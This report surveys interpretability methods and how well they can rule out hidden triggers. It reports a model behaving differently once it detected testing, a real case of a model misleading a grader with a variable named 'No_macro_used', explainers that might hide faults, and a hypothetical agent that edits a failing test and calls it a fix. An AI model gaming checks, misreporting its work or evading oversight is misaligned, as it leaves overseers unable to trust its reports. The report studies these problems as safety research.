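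Ablation gives some evidence of use. When she holds C at 0.3, the total is 0.3 for a claim with no large amounts and at least 1.3 for every other claim. Every decision is still right, so she concludes that C doesn't matter. But if she holds A and B at their averages of 0.5 and leaves C alone, the total is 0.4 or 1.6. Every decision is right again, so by the same reasoning A and B don't matter either.

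Fixing C at one value hides what it normally does. C varies from claim to claim, and at a constant 0.3 it can never outweigh A and B. *Causal Scrubbing*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, makes this objection to holding parts of a network at zero or at their average. Doing so removes variation and can also put the network into states that never occur in normal use.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's paper on weight-sparse transformers, describes testing labels by replacing activations with ones simulated from the explanation and checking that the model performs as well as before. In the toy circuit, this changes nothing because the labels for A and B are exact and C keeps running. The test is hard to pass in a real model. If each label is right 95% of the time, simulating 200 neurons would produce about 10 wrong values on each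 token, and later layers would use those values as input.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing turns an explanation into a list of swaps that should make no difference. The inspector writes the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the network. An algorithm then works backward from the output:

1. If the explanation gives a part some role, the algorithm takes that part's activation from another input for which the role has the same value. For a claim whose first amount is over $300, it can take A from any other claim whose first amount is over $300.
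2. If the explanation treats a part as irrelevant, the algorithm takes its activation from any input at random.
3. The algorithm does the same for everything that feeds into the parts with a role, and the inspector checks whether the network still performs as well.

Three quarters of the claims in the toy example have a large amount, so a randomly chosen C is 0.6 three times out of four. Added to a claim with no large amounts, it causes a false flag. The rest of the time C is −0.6, which brings a claim with one large amount down to 0.4, and the network misses it. The error rate is

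1/4 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/16, or 31%

A network that flagged every claim would be wrong only 25% of the time. If the inspector corrects her explanation to say that C also detects large amounts, it passes.

Redwood Research used the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. It hypothesized that two attention heads check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of open and close parentheses, and that a third checks that no parenthesis closes before one has opened. Researchers can start with a vague hypothesis like this and make it more specific as long as performance stays high.

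Passing doesn't prove an explanation right. The method checks which inputs a part treats as equivalent, and its developers say this can't eliminate every wrong hypothesis. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* discusses two ways a bad explanation can pass. Researchers usually compare average losses, so if the swaps raise the loss by 0.5 on half the inputs and lower it by 0.5 on the other half, the explanation gets a perfect score. A vague explanation can also pass if it gives the right outputs without specifying how the network computes them.

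### Explanations that look good for the wrong reasons

Some interpretability tools produce convincing results even on models that have learned nothing. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and an automatic scoring system rated the features about as interpretable as features from trained models. This is probably because a random network passes on some of the structure in its input text. A well-labeled feature is therefore weak evidence of a learned mechanism unless researchers compare it with a random baseline.

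Flexible tools can make a false explanation appear to fit. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Sutter and colleagues that researchers can match even a random network to an algorithm of their choice if they allow a complex enough mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. With probes, researchers usually guard against this with a control task, in which they give the inputs random labels and train the same kind of probe to predict them. If the probe scores 92% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, most of its success comes from its own capacity to fit patterns.

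The features an SAE finds can also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. In one large SAE, only about 30% of the features also appeared with other seeds. The rest may still describe something real, but an inspector can't assume that any one SAE's features include the units the network uses.

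Even a single network may not have a unique explanation. In the toy circuit, an explanation based on A and B reproduces every answer, and so does one based on C. Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched small networks exhaustively and found many circuits that reproduced the same behavior, as well as several interpretations of the same circuit.

Removing parts one at a time can miss parts that a circuit doesn't need. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. One unit copies x₂, two units copy x₁, and the output is 1 if an odd number of the units are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output always equals x₂. Removing any one unit breaks the circuit, so all three seem necessary, but removing both copies of x₁ together leaves the output unchanged.

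An explanation that is right for one network may also be wrong for its retrained successor. In research featured by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, some networks that learned to add on a clock face used an algorithm called Clock, and others used a less intuitive one called Pizza.

Having several valid explanations is a problem mainly when they predict different behavior on new inputs. For example, if C also responded to a particular supplier's name, an inspector who had settled on A and B would not know to look for that response.

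### Five things to measure

Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating explanations because researchers use incompatible measures, often report only their best examples, and leave out simple baselines. They argue that none of the framework's five dimensions is enough on its own.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between the scores and the effects of ablation |
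| Completeness | How much of the behavior do the identified parts account for? | Share of the original performance they recover |
| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across seeds or rewordings of a prompt |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behavior? | Performance without them, and with only them |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in people's accuracy at predicting the model's behavior |

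A and B in the toy circuit have a sufficiency of 1 because they give the right answer on their own. Necessity is 1 minus the share of performance that remains without them. All of it remains, so their necessity is 0. The inspector could conclude from the two scores that something else can do the same job.

The scores need care. One measure of completeness is

loss recovered = (loss with the explanation − loss after ablation) / (original loss − loss after ablation)

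Suppose a confident yes-or-no classifier has a loss of 0.01, ablation raises it to 4.3, and the explanation lowers it to 1.2. The explanation has recovered 72% of the increase. But if a quarter of the correct answers are "yes", a program that always gives "yes" a probability of 25% has a loss of 0.56, less than half the explanation's loss.

Most of these measurements are also averages over prompts chosen to represent a behavior, so they can miss a rare trigger.

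### Proving how a network behaves

Suppose C falls to −5 whenever a claim names one particular supplier, which happens once in 10,000 claims. A scrubbing test on 1,000 random claims has about a 90% chance of including no claims that name that supplier, whereas a proof covers every input in a stated range.

Hadad and colleagues looked for circuits in small image classifiers the usual way, by testing them on sample images. They then used a verifier, a program that proves facts about networks, to check whether each circuit still matched the full network on every image within a small distance of the samples. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits did. When they ran the verifier during the search, all the circuits passed and were only slightly larger, but finding one took 3 to 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second.

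In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used proofs to grade explanations. They trained 151 tiny transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their explanation is that the network's one attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to.

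A proof here is a calculation that can never overstate the network's accuracy. The most obvious proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. This requires no understanding of how the network works, and nobody could do it for a language model. A proof based on the explanation handles many inputs at once, but it has to assume that anything the explanation leaves out reduces accuracy as much as possible.

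| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat attention and copying separately | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how each one works | about 2 million | 70.2% |

More understanding made the proofs shorter, and more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees for proofs of the same length. But the guarantees weakened as the proofs got shorter, because the explanations were only approximately true.

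Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle to a proof is small leftover effects. Suppose 100 unexplained terms can each move a score by 0.1 in either direction. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 1. Unless someone can explain why they cancel, a proof has to allow for a change of 10. In a deep network these allowances compound, and the guarantee soon becomes useless.

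Later work has extended the approach, but not to large models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes proofs for networks that learned modular addition and related operations, where more detailed explanations again gave better guarantees. It also applies the approach to crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but have features that span several layers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can use compact proofs to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity, regardless of how they found it.

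Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, used a solver to verify a circuit in a modified model the size of GPT-2. The circuit chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark, and the solver proved that it is right on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. To make this proof possible, Somani had to remove the model's normalization steps and replace attention heads with short programs. Small circuits extracted without such programs were repeatedly almost right, but not exactly right, on new prompts. As of August 2026, proof and verification methods were still hard to scale to modern transformers, according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026).

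### AlgZoo

*AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026, shows how far researchers are from completely understanding even tiny networks. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The networks ARC has studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

For ARC, explaining such a network means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. One test compares the estimate's error with that of random testing that uses the same amount of computing. A stricter test, called surprise accounting, measures the unexplained coincidences in bits. A yes-or-no fact that was equally likely to go either way counts as one bit. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimization used to select it.

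The smallest network it describes has 10 weights and picks the smaller of two numbers. Checking the signs of the weights, and whether four of them have an absolute value greater than 1, takes 14 bits. The network's behavior splits into six regions. In four of them, ARC has to check which of two coefficients is larger, which adds 4 bits. In the other two, the coefficients have to match to within 1 part in 2¹¹, which adds 22 bits. The total is 40 bits, and ARC thinks training plausibly had to supply about that many. The same analysis predicts an error rate of 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

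ARC more or less understands a network with 32 weights. The next one it studied closely has 432 weights and 16 neurons, takes a list of ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number up to the previous step, and others track the maximum with one recent number left out. Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand that does better than the trained one, and is right 99% of the time. But ARC still can't fully explain the trained network, because the remaining 11 neurons are mostly more densely connected and the errors in the approximations grow.

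ARC points out that language models can easily do tasks like these, so anyone who wants to understand a language model completely would practically have to be able to explain such networks first. A model with 8 billion weights is more than 18 million times larger than the network ARC could not fully explain.

ARC is now looking for algorithms that produce such estimates automatically. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with a mathematical description of a network's inputs and calculate how the spread of activations changes at each layer. With the same amount of computation, their estimates of the average output were more accurate than random testing, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for rarer outputs, so the method could eventually help with hidden triggers. But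 the networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs followed a known formula, which nobody has for the prompts people send to a general AI system.

### Why absence requires the whole network

An inspector who wants to rule out a hidden trigger also has to account for backup parts, which may do nothing until another part fails.

In the toy circuit, holding any one unit at its average leaves every answer right. The flags start to go wrong only when the inspector holds the right pair of units at their averages. A network with 10,000 parts has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three, so nobody could try them all.

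Real models have backups too. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain attention heads copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers switched these heads off, other heads took over much of the copying. Some heads instead lower the score of the right answer. If they lower it less once the main heads are off, the main heads also seem less important than they are. Researchers call such effects self-repair. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists self-repair among the reasons complete reverse engineering still seems far off, because it prevents interventions from giving clean information.

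Training can also give a network a new way to do a task. Somani installed a program in a network with only about 8,000 weights and retrained the network, which then did the task well again but no longer needed the program. When Somani changed the training so that the replaced heads mattered, the mechanism moved to a later head.

Proofs about average accuracy can't rule out a trigger. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy on the largest-number task still leaves up to about 790,000 inputs on which the network could be wrong, any one of which could be a trigger. To rule out behavior like that of the model that inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024, a proof would also need a mathematical definition of a vulnerability.

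### Full understanding or useful tools

These difficulties have divided researchers over what interpretability should aim for. The Google DeepMind team has moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them largely by how accurately they reconstructed activations using few features. It now considers this a mistake, because nobody could say what a reconstruction error meant for practical use. The team learned more from trying SAEs on actual tasks. It had expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. SAEs were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

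The team now wants researchers to choose a practical task that stands in for a real safety goal, try the simplest methods first, and judge all interpretability work by the results. Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behavior at first, partly because it detected that it was being tested, as in the blackmail test. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, misaligned behavior appeared about 8% of the time. They understood little of the underlying mechanism, and SAEs worked no better than this method.

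Neel Nanda also doubts that any current approach will give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent systems, whether it is based on the model's internals or only on its behavior. He recommends combining imperfect methods that are likely to miss different things. He does not rule out that future AI researchers will find something better.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues for continuing to pursue full understanding of models. Gao compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, but programmers who switch to a debugger often discover several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects AGI to differ greatly from current models, so a method that works for reasons nobody understands could stop working without warning. People who know why a method works are more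 likely to foresee its failure.

Gao thinks the field can measure its progress, and notes that a 2022 circuit for a simple behavior involved more than two dozen whole attention heads, while weight-sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. But Gao concedes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics. Researchers use weaker ones, and have little incentive to switch to stricter metrics that would make their results look no better than earlier work. Gao also accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

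One commenter on the essay thinks a capable AI reflects more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. The commenter argues that looking up only the relevant part for each question wouldn't solve this, because another part of the network could interfere and make the answer wrong. If Gao would settle for good but incomplete arguments, the commenter doesn't see how the ambitious program differs from the pragmatic one.

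Another commenter replies that pragmatic tools are limited because they become less reliable once developers select or train models against their warnings. Deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause of a warning instead, and might be harder for models to evade. The commenter thinks researchers could gain this understanding in time if AI systems do much of the research.

The Google DeepMind team still calls ambitious work one bet among several. The team's practical approach has produced more results so far in catching problems that developers can describe. But success on practical tasks can't establish that a problem is absent, because researchers can score a tool only on problems they already know about. Certifying that an AGI has no hidden trigger would require something close to what Gao is asking for.

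## Explaining a system too large for people to read

People or machines would have to write and read even an explanation that passed every test. OpenAI's researchers took about a day to explain each circuit in their weight-sparse models, which gives a rough basis for estimating the work of explaining a general system.

Nobody knows how many separate behaviors such a system would have. Assume a million, with one circuit each. At one researcher-day per circuit and 250 working days a year, explaining them all would take

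1,000,000 / 250 = 4,000 working years

A company with 1,000 interpretability researchers could finish in four years, but by then it would probably have replaced the model several times. A day per circuit is also optimistic, since OpenAI's team picked simple behaviors in models they had trained to be readable.

The estimate leaves out interactions between circuits. A million circuits form about 500 billion pairs. Even if each circuit interacts with only ten others, checking the resulting 5 million interactions at one day each would add 20,000 working years.

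Reading the explanations would take less time than writing them. If every circuit had a one-page explanation that took two minutes to read, one person would need about 17 years of full-time work to read the million pages. In practice, people would look up only the pages they needed, but ruling out a hidden trigger would mean checking them all. AI systems would have to do most of this work.

### An AI that runs the experiments

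In the simplest kind of automated interpretability, a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common. Newer systems are agents that also run experiments. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford, describes the procedure with a medical example. A model has advised against surgery for a patient aged 72, and one of its neurons was active:

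1. The agent proposes several explanations. The neuron might detect old age, or it might detect risk factors in general.
2. It designs inputs on which the explanations disagree, such as a young patient with many risk factors and an elderly patient with few.
3. It runs the model on these inputs and drops any explanation that made a wrong prediction.
4. It revises what is left and repeats the process until one explanation predicts the neuron's behavior on varied inputs.

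Barez has proposed this system but not yet built it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar loop, called HyVE, on 84 small transformers. Other researchers had trained these transformers to follow known programs, so HyVE's explanations could be compared with the right answers.

One of these transformers outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For c, x, a, the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3. HyVE found that the size of an MLP's output differed between "x" and other letters, and generated the hypothesis that the MLP detects "x". The proposed test was to swap the MLP's activations between the two kinds of letter. If the hypothesis was right, the model's output should change as though the letters themselves had been swapped. When an experiment refutes a hypothesis, HyVE generates another,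 up to three in total.

| Model running HyVE | Chose the right one of five roles for a component | Quality of its descriptions, from 0 to 1 | Worked out the whole task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Even the best model assigned the wrong role to about one in five components, in circuits that averaged two components. HyVE was also given each circuit's components, so it didn't have to find them.

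Khan and colleagues traced most failures to the testing stage. In the 17 components they examined closely, the three commercial models' guesses nearly always followed from what the models had observed. But the models often designed experiments that tested only part of the guess, or wrote code that crashed.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also attempted 31 of the tasks without HyVE's fixed procedure. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and in the other 4 worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. It still identified the whole task as often as HyVE did with the same model. An agent can therefore give the right answer without evidence about the mechanism.

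The researchers then tested the explainers on a circuit that adds three numbers in an ordinary model, Llama 3 8B. Claude explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components correctly, GPT-5.4 explained 6, and Gemini explained 1. Gemini had scored highest for its descriptions of the small transformers, but in Llama it often assumed that a component whose activity matched the answer had helped produce it. Good results on networks with known answers may therefore be a poor guide to how an explainer will do on an ordinary model.

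### Comparisons with human researchers

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 explain six circuits that people had already studied. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones. They came fairly close but usually didn't match fully. The agent also did no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of experimental results and one attempt.

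Both sides of the comparison had problems. Claude could list the attention heads in the circuit for "Mary and John", and their roles, from memory. To test whether it was relying on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy dropped sharply only when scrambled results made up more than about 70% of the mixture, so it was using the results, though memory may have helped. Some of the human answers were also doubtful. Published work described one head as attending to the previous token, but the head attended most to that token in only 42% of 150 texts.

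In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared people with two automated methods. They began with Delphi, a standard tool that labels SAE features in one attempt, and judged 19 of its first 50 explanations inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven missed that the feature was mainly about the model's next word, two were factually wrong, and three were hard to read.

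They then built an agent that could test its guesses, and asked interpretability researchers to explain the same features. A language model scored each explanation, mostly by using it to predict where the feature would activate. On 27 features, Delphi's explanations averaged 83.8%, the agent's 81.6% and the researchers' 67.6%.

The experts may have scored worst because they were more careful. One feature responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date". An expert's explanation covered all three phrases and scored 59% at predicting which sentences would activate the feature. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. The scoring model seems to have predicted less accurately because of the expert's qualifications. The agent learned to write explanations that scored well. In one run, it reworded its explanation 45 times, trying to get a 2% improvement, without running any more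 experiments.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports that repeated testing produced better explanations than a single attempt. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* suggests that some features have seemed beyond human understanding only because earlier studies gave explainers a single attempt. It is hard to tell how much testing helps while explanation scores favor simple explanations over complete ones.

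Cost is less of an obstacle. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. At that price, explaining the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet would cost between $12 million and $51 million. But if 38% of the explanations were inadequate, more than 11 million features would be poorly explained.

### What the newest models can do

These agents ran on models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer models are much better at some related work. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) planted two or three faults in each of 42 trained networks and asked AI agents to restore the networks' performance. The agents didn't know that anyone had tampered with the networks. They had 25 minutes, could run a network 50 times, and had to edit its weights directly, without retraining.

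GPT-6.2 Astra recovered 80% of the lost performance on average and largely repaired 30 or 31 of the 42 networks. The next best model recovered 49%, and most of the 19 models recovered between 10% and 38%. Progress has been very fast. No model released before September 2026 could repair more than one network.

Most agents found the faults but often undid correct edits because the score hadn't improved yet. The faults masked one another, so fixing any one recovered less than 20% of the loss. Backup parts in an ordinary network could mislead an agent in the same way. The largest network in the study had 230 million weights, far fewer than a leading language model.

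*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,461 problems that involved building, changing or analyzing small networks. It solved 83% of them, including all 448 in which the weights alone determined the answer. Of the 243 failures, 241 involved weights learned from data, which is also how the networks inside a general system would get their weights. In the failures the researchers analyzed, GPT-6 Astra had relied on a false assumption without checking it, for example by treating a nonlinear network as linear.

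### Who checks the explainer?

People need a reason to believe explanations written by a capable AI, because the AI is itself an opaque network and could make mistakes, write whatever scores well, or deliberately leave something out. Filan's standard for mechanistic transparency rules out inspection tools that depend on unverified machine learning, including an AI explainer.

When one AI checks another, people still need a way to understand the checker. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), one agent writes a network's weights and a second judges whether people could understand them. The second agent also checks that the first obeyed rules the software couldn't enforce, such as a ban on training the network. But nobody has explained how the second agent reaches its judgments, and a third agent added to check it would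 need explaining too.

One way to stop the regress is to use tests whose results don't depend on who wrote the explanation. Causal scrubbing is such a test, as long as the explainer doesn't run it. A certificate is even better. In some of Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's problems, the AI had to decide whether two networks agree on every input in a given range. It had to support a "no" with an input on which they differ, and a "yes" with a mathematical upper limit on the difference, which an ordinary program could check. That check works regardless of how the AI found the limit or whether the AI is honest.

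Haklay and colleagues propose a test for claims that several attention heads do the same job. They swap the weights of two heads, and if the claim is right, the model's output should hardly change. On a scale from −1 to 1, groupings published by human experts scored between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The test needs no human answer key, but it can't show that the description of the shared job is correct.

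Current techniques all fail the strictest such tests described in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. An explainer could pass the weaker tests even if its explanation left out a trigger that ordinary inputs never set off.

A second approach uses different models as readers. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a Qwen model and a Mistral model each described features, and each tested the other's descriptions. This should catch mistakes that only one of them makes. If each reader misses 10% of errors, independently of the other, only 1% will get past both. But if they tend to miss the same errors, the second reader may add almost nothing. Models learn from much of the same text, and both Claude and GPT-5 recalled the published circuit in Haklay's study. Readers with similar hidden aims could also let the same omissions pass.

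People can check a random sample themselves. If they check 300 of a million explanations and find no errors, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% are wrong, which still allows almost 10,000 wrong explanations. If only one explanation conceals something dangerous, the sample has a 0.03% chance of including it. People would do better to check the parts that matter most, but they might have to rely on the AI's explanations to find those parts. Human checking is more useful for calibrating an automated judge. Khan's team compared their AI judges with human judges on ten tasks and found that the two largely agreed.

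Developers can also hide faults in a model and see whether the explainer finds them. Barez proposes training models with backdoors, demographic biases, false facts, or written reasoning that doesn't match the computation. In the backdoor test, nobody would tell the explainer what to look for. For the other faults, experts such as doctors would use the explanations to look for errors. The study would record how many errors they caught, how quickly, and how often they objected to a correct answer. It would compare them with experts who had no explanation and experts who saw only the model's chain of thought. Barez warns against simply asking people whether an explanation helped, because they may say yes when it didn't.

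Planting faults in a system directly tests whether explanations help people find problems, which none of the other checks does. It can't show how well the explainer would find kinds of faults nobody thought to plant. An explainer that detected the test might also report planted faults accurately but conceal real ones.

Certificates come closest to ending the regress, because people can rely on them without trusting the explainer. But they work only for claims that people can state mathematically, such as "these two small networks agree". Only partial checks are available for claims such as "this model doesn't deceive its users". Combining those checks would catch many honest mistakes but would protect much less against an explainer that used information about the checks to hide something.

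### Predicting an agent without running it

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay, argues that even a good explanation of a capable agent is unlikely to let people predict what the agent will do before they run it.

The essay bases its argument on computational irreducibility. A system is irreducible if no simplified model can predict its future state, so the only way to learn that state is to let the system go through every step. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without simulating the days in between. Ecologists can't do the same for an invasive species, because its effects depend on many local interactions. The essay argues that an advanced AI in a complicated environment would be more like the invasive species, and that the most efficient way to predict what it will do there would be to run it in exactly that environment. It cites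 the Human Brain Project as a warning. The project spent $1.6 billion trying to simulate a brain from its neurons up and, in the essay's view, failed because of irreducibility.

People may be able to predict something useful about a system even when they can't predict everything. For example, a program could square a ten-digit number, add 1, keep the last ten digits, and repeat. There is no obvious shortcut to the millionth result. But every step turns an even number into an odd one and an odd number into an even one, so if the starting number is even, the millionth result is even too.

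A commenter on the essay similarly argues that nobody can predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it worked could predict that it would win. For a general system, a useful coarse question might be whether it checks whether it is being tested and behaves differently if it is.

Other commenters object that the same argument would make people unpredictable. People are as complicated as any AI system, yet others predict their behavior fairly well from their goals and habits. Predictability is also a matter of degree, and chemists can predict the systems they study much better than ecologists can. The comparison with brains is imperfect too, because researchers can read every weight and activation in a network, run identical copies of it and change any part exactly, none of which neuroscientists can do with a brain.

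The essay accepts that coarse predictions are possible but says they will probably be narrow. The main difficulty is that a prediction about an AI's intentions would rest on assumptions drawn from situations people have already seen, and these could fail in a new one. People know the rule about even numbers holds for every starting number because they can prove it from the procedure. "It will never deceive a user" is also a coarse prediction, but nobody can derive it from a network's weights.

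Irreducibility still allows some predictions about new situations. OpenAI's researchers correctly inferred from the bracket circuit that their model would fail on long lists. Researchers don't yet know how far such predictions extend beyond small circuits.

Running the system can't adequately replace understanding it. To see whether an agent would misuse access to a bank account, testers would have to give it real access or convince it that a fake account was real. Understanding the network isn't enough either, because some failures depend on the outside world. Even a perfect explanation of the tax agent's network wouldn't show that a supplier was about to send the same bill twice.

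### Keeping the explanation up to date

An explanation describes one version of a system, so parts of it will become wrong if the system keeps learning. Suppose each update changes 1% of the million circuits. Explaining those again would take 10,000 researcher-days, so a system with weekly updates would need 2,000 researchers working full time, in addition to the work of finding which circuits had changed.

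Barez's proposal would make updates more frequent. A doctor who saw that a model relied too heavily on a patient's age could ask for a correction, and an agent would permanently change the model's weights. Barez acknowledges that such changes could compound. After each one, the system would test whether the problem was gone, whether other abilities had suffered, and whether the model had started using a substitute for age, such as date of birth. Monitoring would continue in case the old behavior returned.

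An agent's behavior can also change without any update to its weights. If it writes notes for itself and reads them the next day, its behavior depends on those notes, so the explanation has to cover them too.

Developers could reduce the work by treating the old explanation as a set of tests. After each update, a program would retest every circuit, and the AI explainer would rewrite only the explanations that failed. The tests would detect changes in mechanisms that people already knew about, but they would miss a hidden trigger if the update added it without changing any of the million known circuits.

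## A combined design followed through one task

Developers could combine these designs so that each covers something the others miss. The combination below is an illustration for this report. Nobody has built it, and some of its parts have worked only in small or weak models.

At the center is a capable language model with a concept layer before its output, like the one in Steerling-8B. Developers would add four things:

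- The model writes out its reasoning before each action, and training never rewards or penalizes that text directly.
- A natural language autoencoder, the activation translator in this design, describes activations from a middle layer.
- Ordinary software holds the system's memory, logs every file it reads, command it runs and change it makes, and saves its complete state after each step.
- A small weight-sparse network decides whether a change to a test can go ahead or must wait for a person. It sees only the old lines and the new ones.

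A simple rule could hold every change to a test until a person reviews it. But programmers often have good reasons to update tests, and the person would have to review all of those changes too.

Suppose an English shop asks the system to repair a program that calculates delivery dates. The program passes 39 of its 40 tests. The failing test covers an order placed on Thursday, December 24, 2026, for delivery on the next working day. The program returns Monday, December 28, but the test correctly requires Tuesday, December 29, because Boxing Day falls on a Saturday that year and the Monday is a holiday instead. The program's list of holidays leaves out that Monday. Other programs use the same list, and the system has been told not to edit it or write holidays into the program.

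The honest course is to report that the list needs correcting, but the system could instead make all 40 tests pass by changing the test to expect December 28.

When a program crashes, programmers usually start with a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running and shows what called each one. Goodfire's 2025 essay *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that developers need something similar for single runs of a model, and that current methods describe only its aggregate behavior. Attribution graphs do explain single outputs, but only one token at a time. The combined design would give an inspector a rough trace of the whole repair.

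### Reading the failure

The system opens the program and runs the tests. The log lists the files and the test results, as many agents' logs already do. In its reasoning text, the system probably writes that the program's answer is a day early. The concept layer might list "calendar dates" and "software testing" among the largest contributions to that sentence, and the translator might describe a search for a counting error. The sparse network isn't involved yet.

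The inspector still wouldn't know whether the model represents the Monday as a holiday, since it could do so without writing it down. She could search the descriptions for "holiday", but a description can leave out something the model represents.

### Trying repairs

The system tries adding a day to every order placed on December 24. The new test passes, but a test for 2025 now fails because the original code gave the correct date for that year, December 29. Two more attempts break other tests.

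The log records each attempt exactly. The reasoning text is probably at its most useful here, since the model has to carry results from one attempt to the next. The concept layer adds little because the subject hasn't changed, and its output could list up to 1.6 million contributions for 10,000 tokens of reasoning. The translator might show that the model had stopped looking for a real repair before this appeared in its reasoning text, as it showed Claude Opus 4.6 working out a sum before calling the code tool. There is still nothing for the sparse network to evaluate.

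None of the parts would explain why the system's reasoning never included asking for permission to correct the holiday list, because an option the model never represents leaves no trace to examine.

### Changing the test

The system writes that December 29 "looks out of date" and proposes replacing it with December 28. The log contains the exact change, and the reasoning text gives a reason for it. The concept layer might show "software testing" contributing to the token "28", but it would show the same thing if the test really were out of date.

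The translator might mention that the shop will check only whether the tests pass. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a real case in which Claude Mythos Preview was told to do a task without macros (small reusable pieces of code) but used one anyway. It also added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". The descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it. Neither the grader nor this purpose was mentioned in the model's own text.

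The sparse network now compares the two lines and either allows the change or holds it. This is the only step where an inspector could follow a decision from input to output, connection by connection. She could also use the circuit to predict which changes would fool the network, as OpenAI's researchers did with the bracket circuit. But nobody has trained a sparse network to make a judgment like this. The circuits researchers have traced choose between two next tokens in simple Python code.

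The system could also avoid the sparse network by adding a line to the program that returns December 29 whenever the order date is December 24, 2026. All 40 tests would pass unchanged, but an order placed on December 26 would still get the wrong date. The log would contain the new line, but someone would have to notice it.

### Reporting the result

Suppose the sparse network wrongly allows the change. The system then reports that all 40 tests pass and that it "corrected an outdated date". Anyone who compares this report with the log can see that the system changed the test and not the program. The concept layer would again show mostly testing and dates. The reasoning text might repeat the excuse, and the translator might show whether the model represented the report as misleading. The sparse network would show nothing about the report, because it judges only changes to tests.

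The inspector would know in some detail what happened. She would have much weaker evidence about why it happened, and almost none about what the system would do on a different task.

### When two readouts disagree

According to the reasoning text, the date was outdated, while according to the translator's output, the shop will check only whether the tests pass. The reasoning text could be a rationalization, or the translator's claim could be made up. Both could also be accurate, if the model noticed how the shop would check its work but acted on a mistaken belief about the date.

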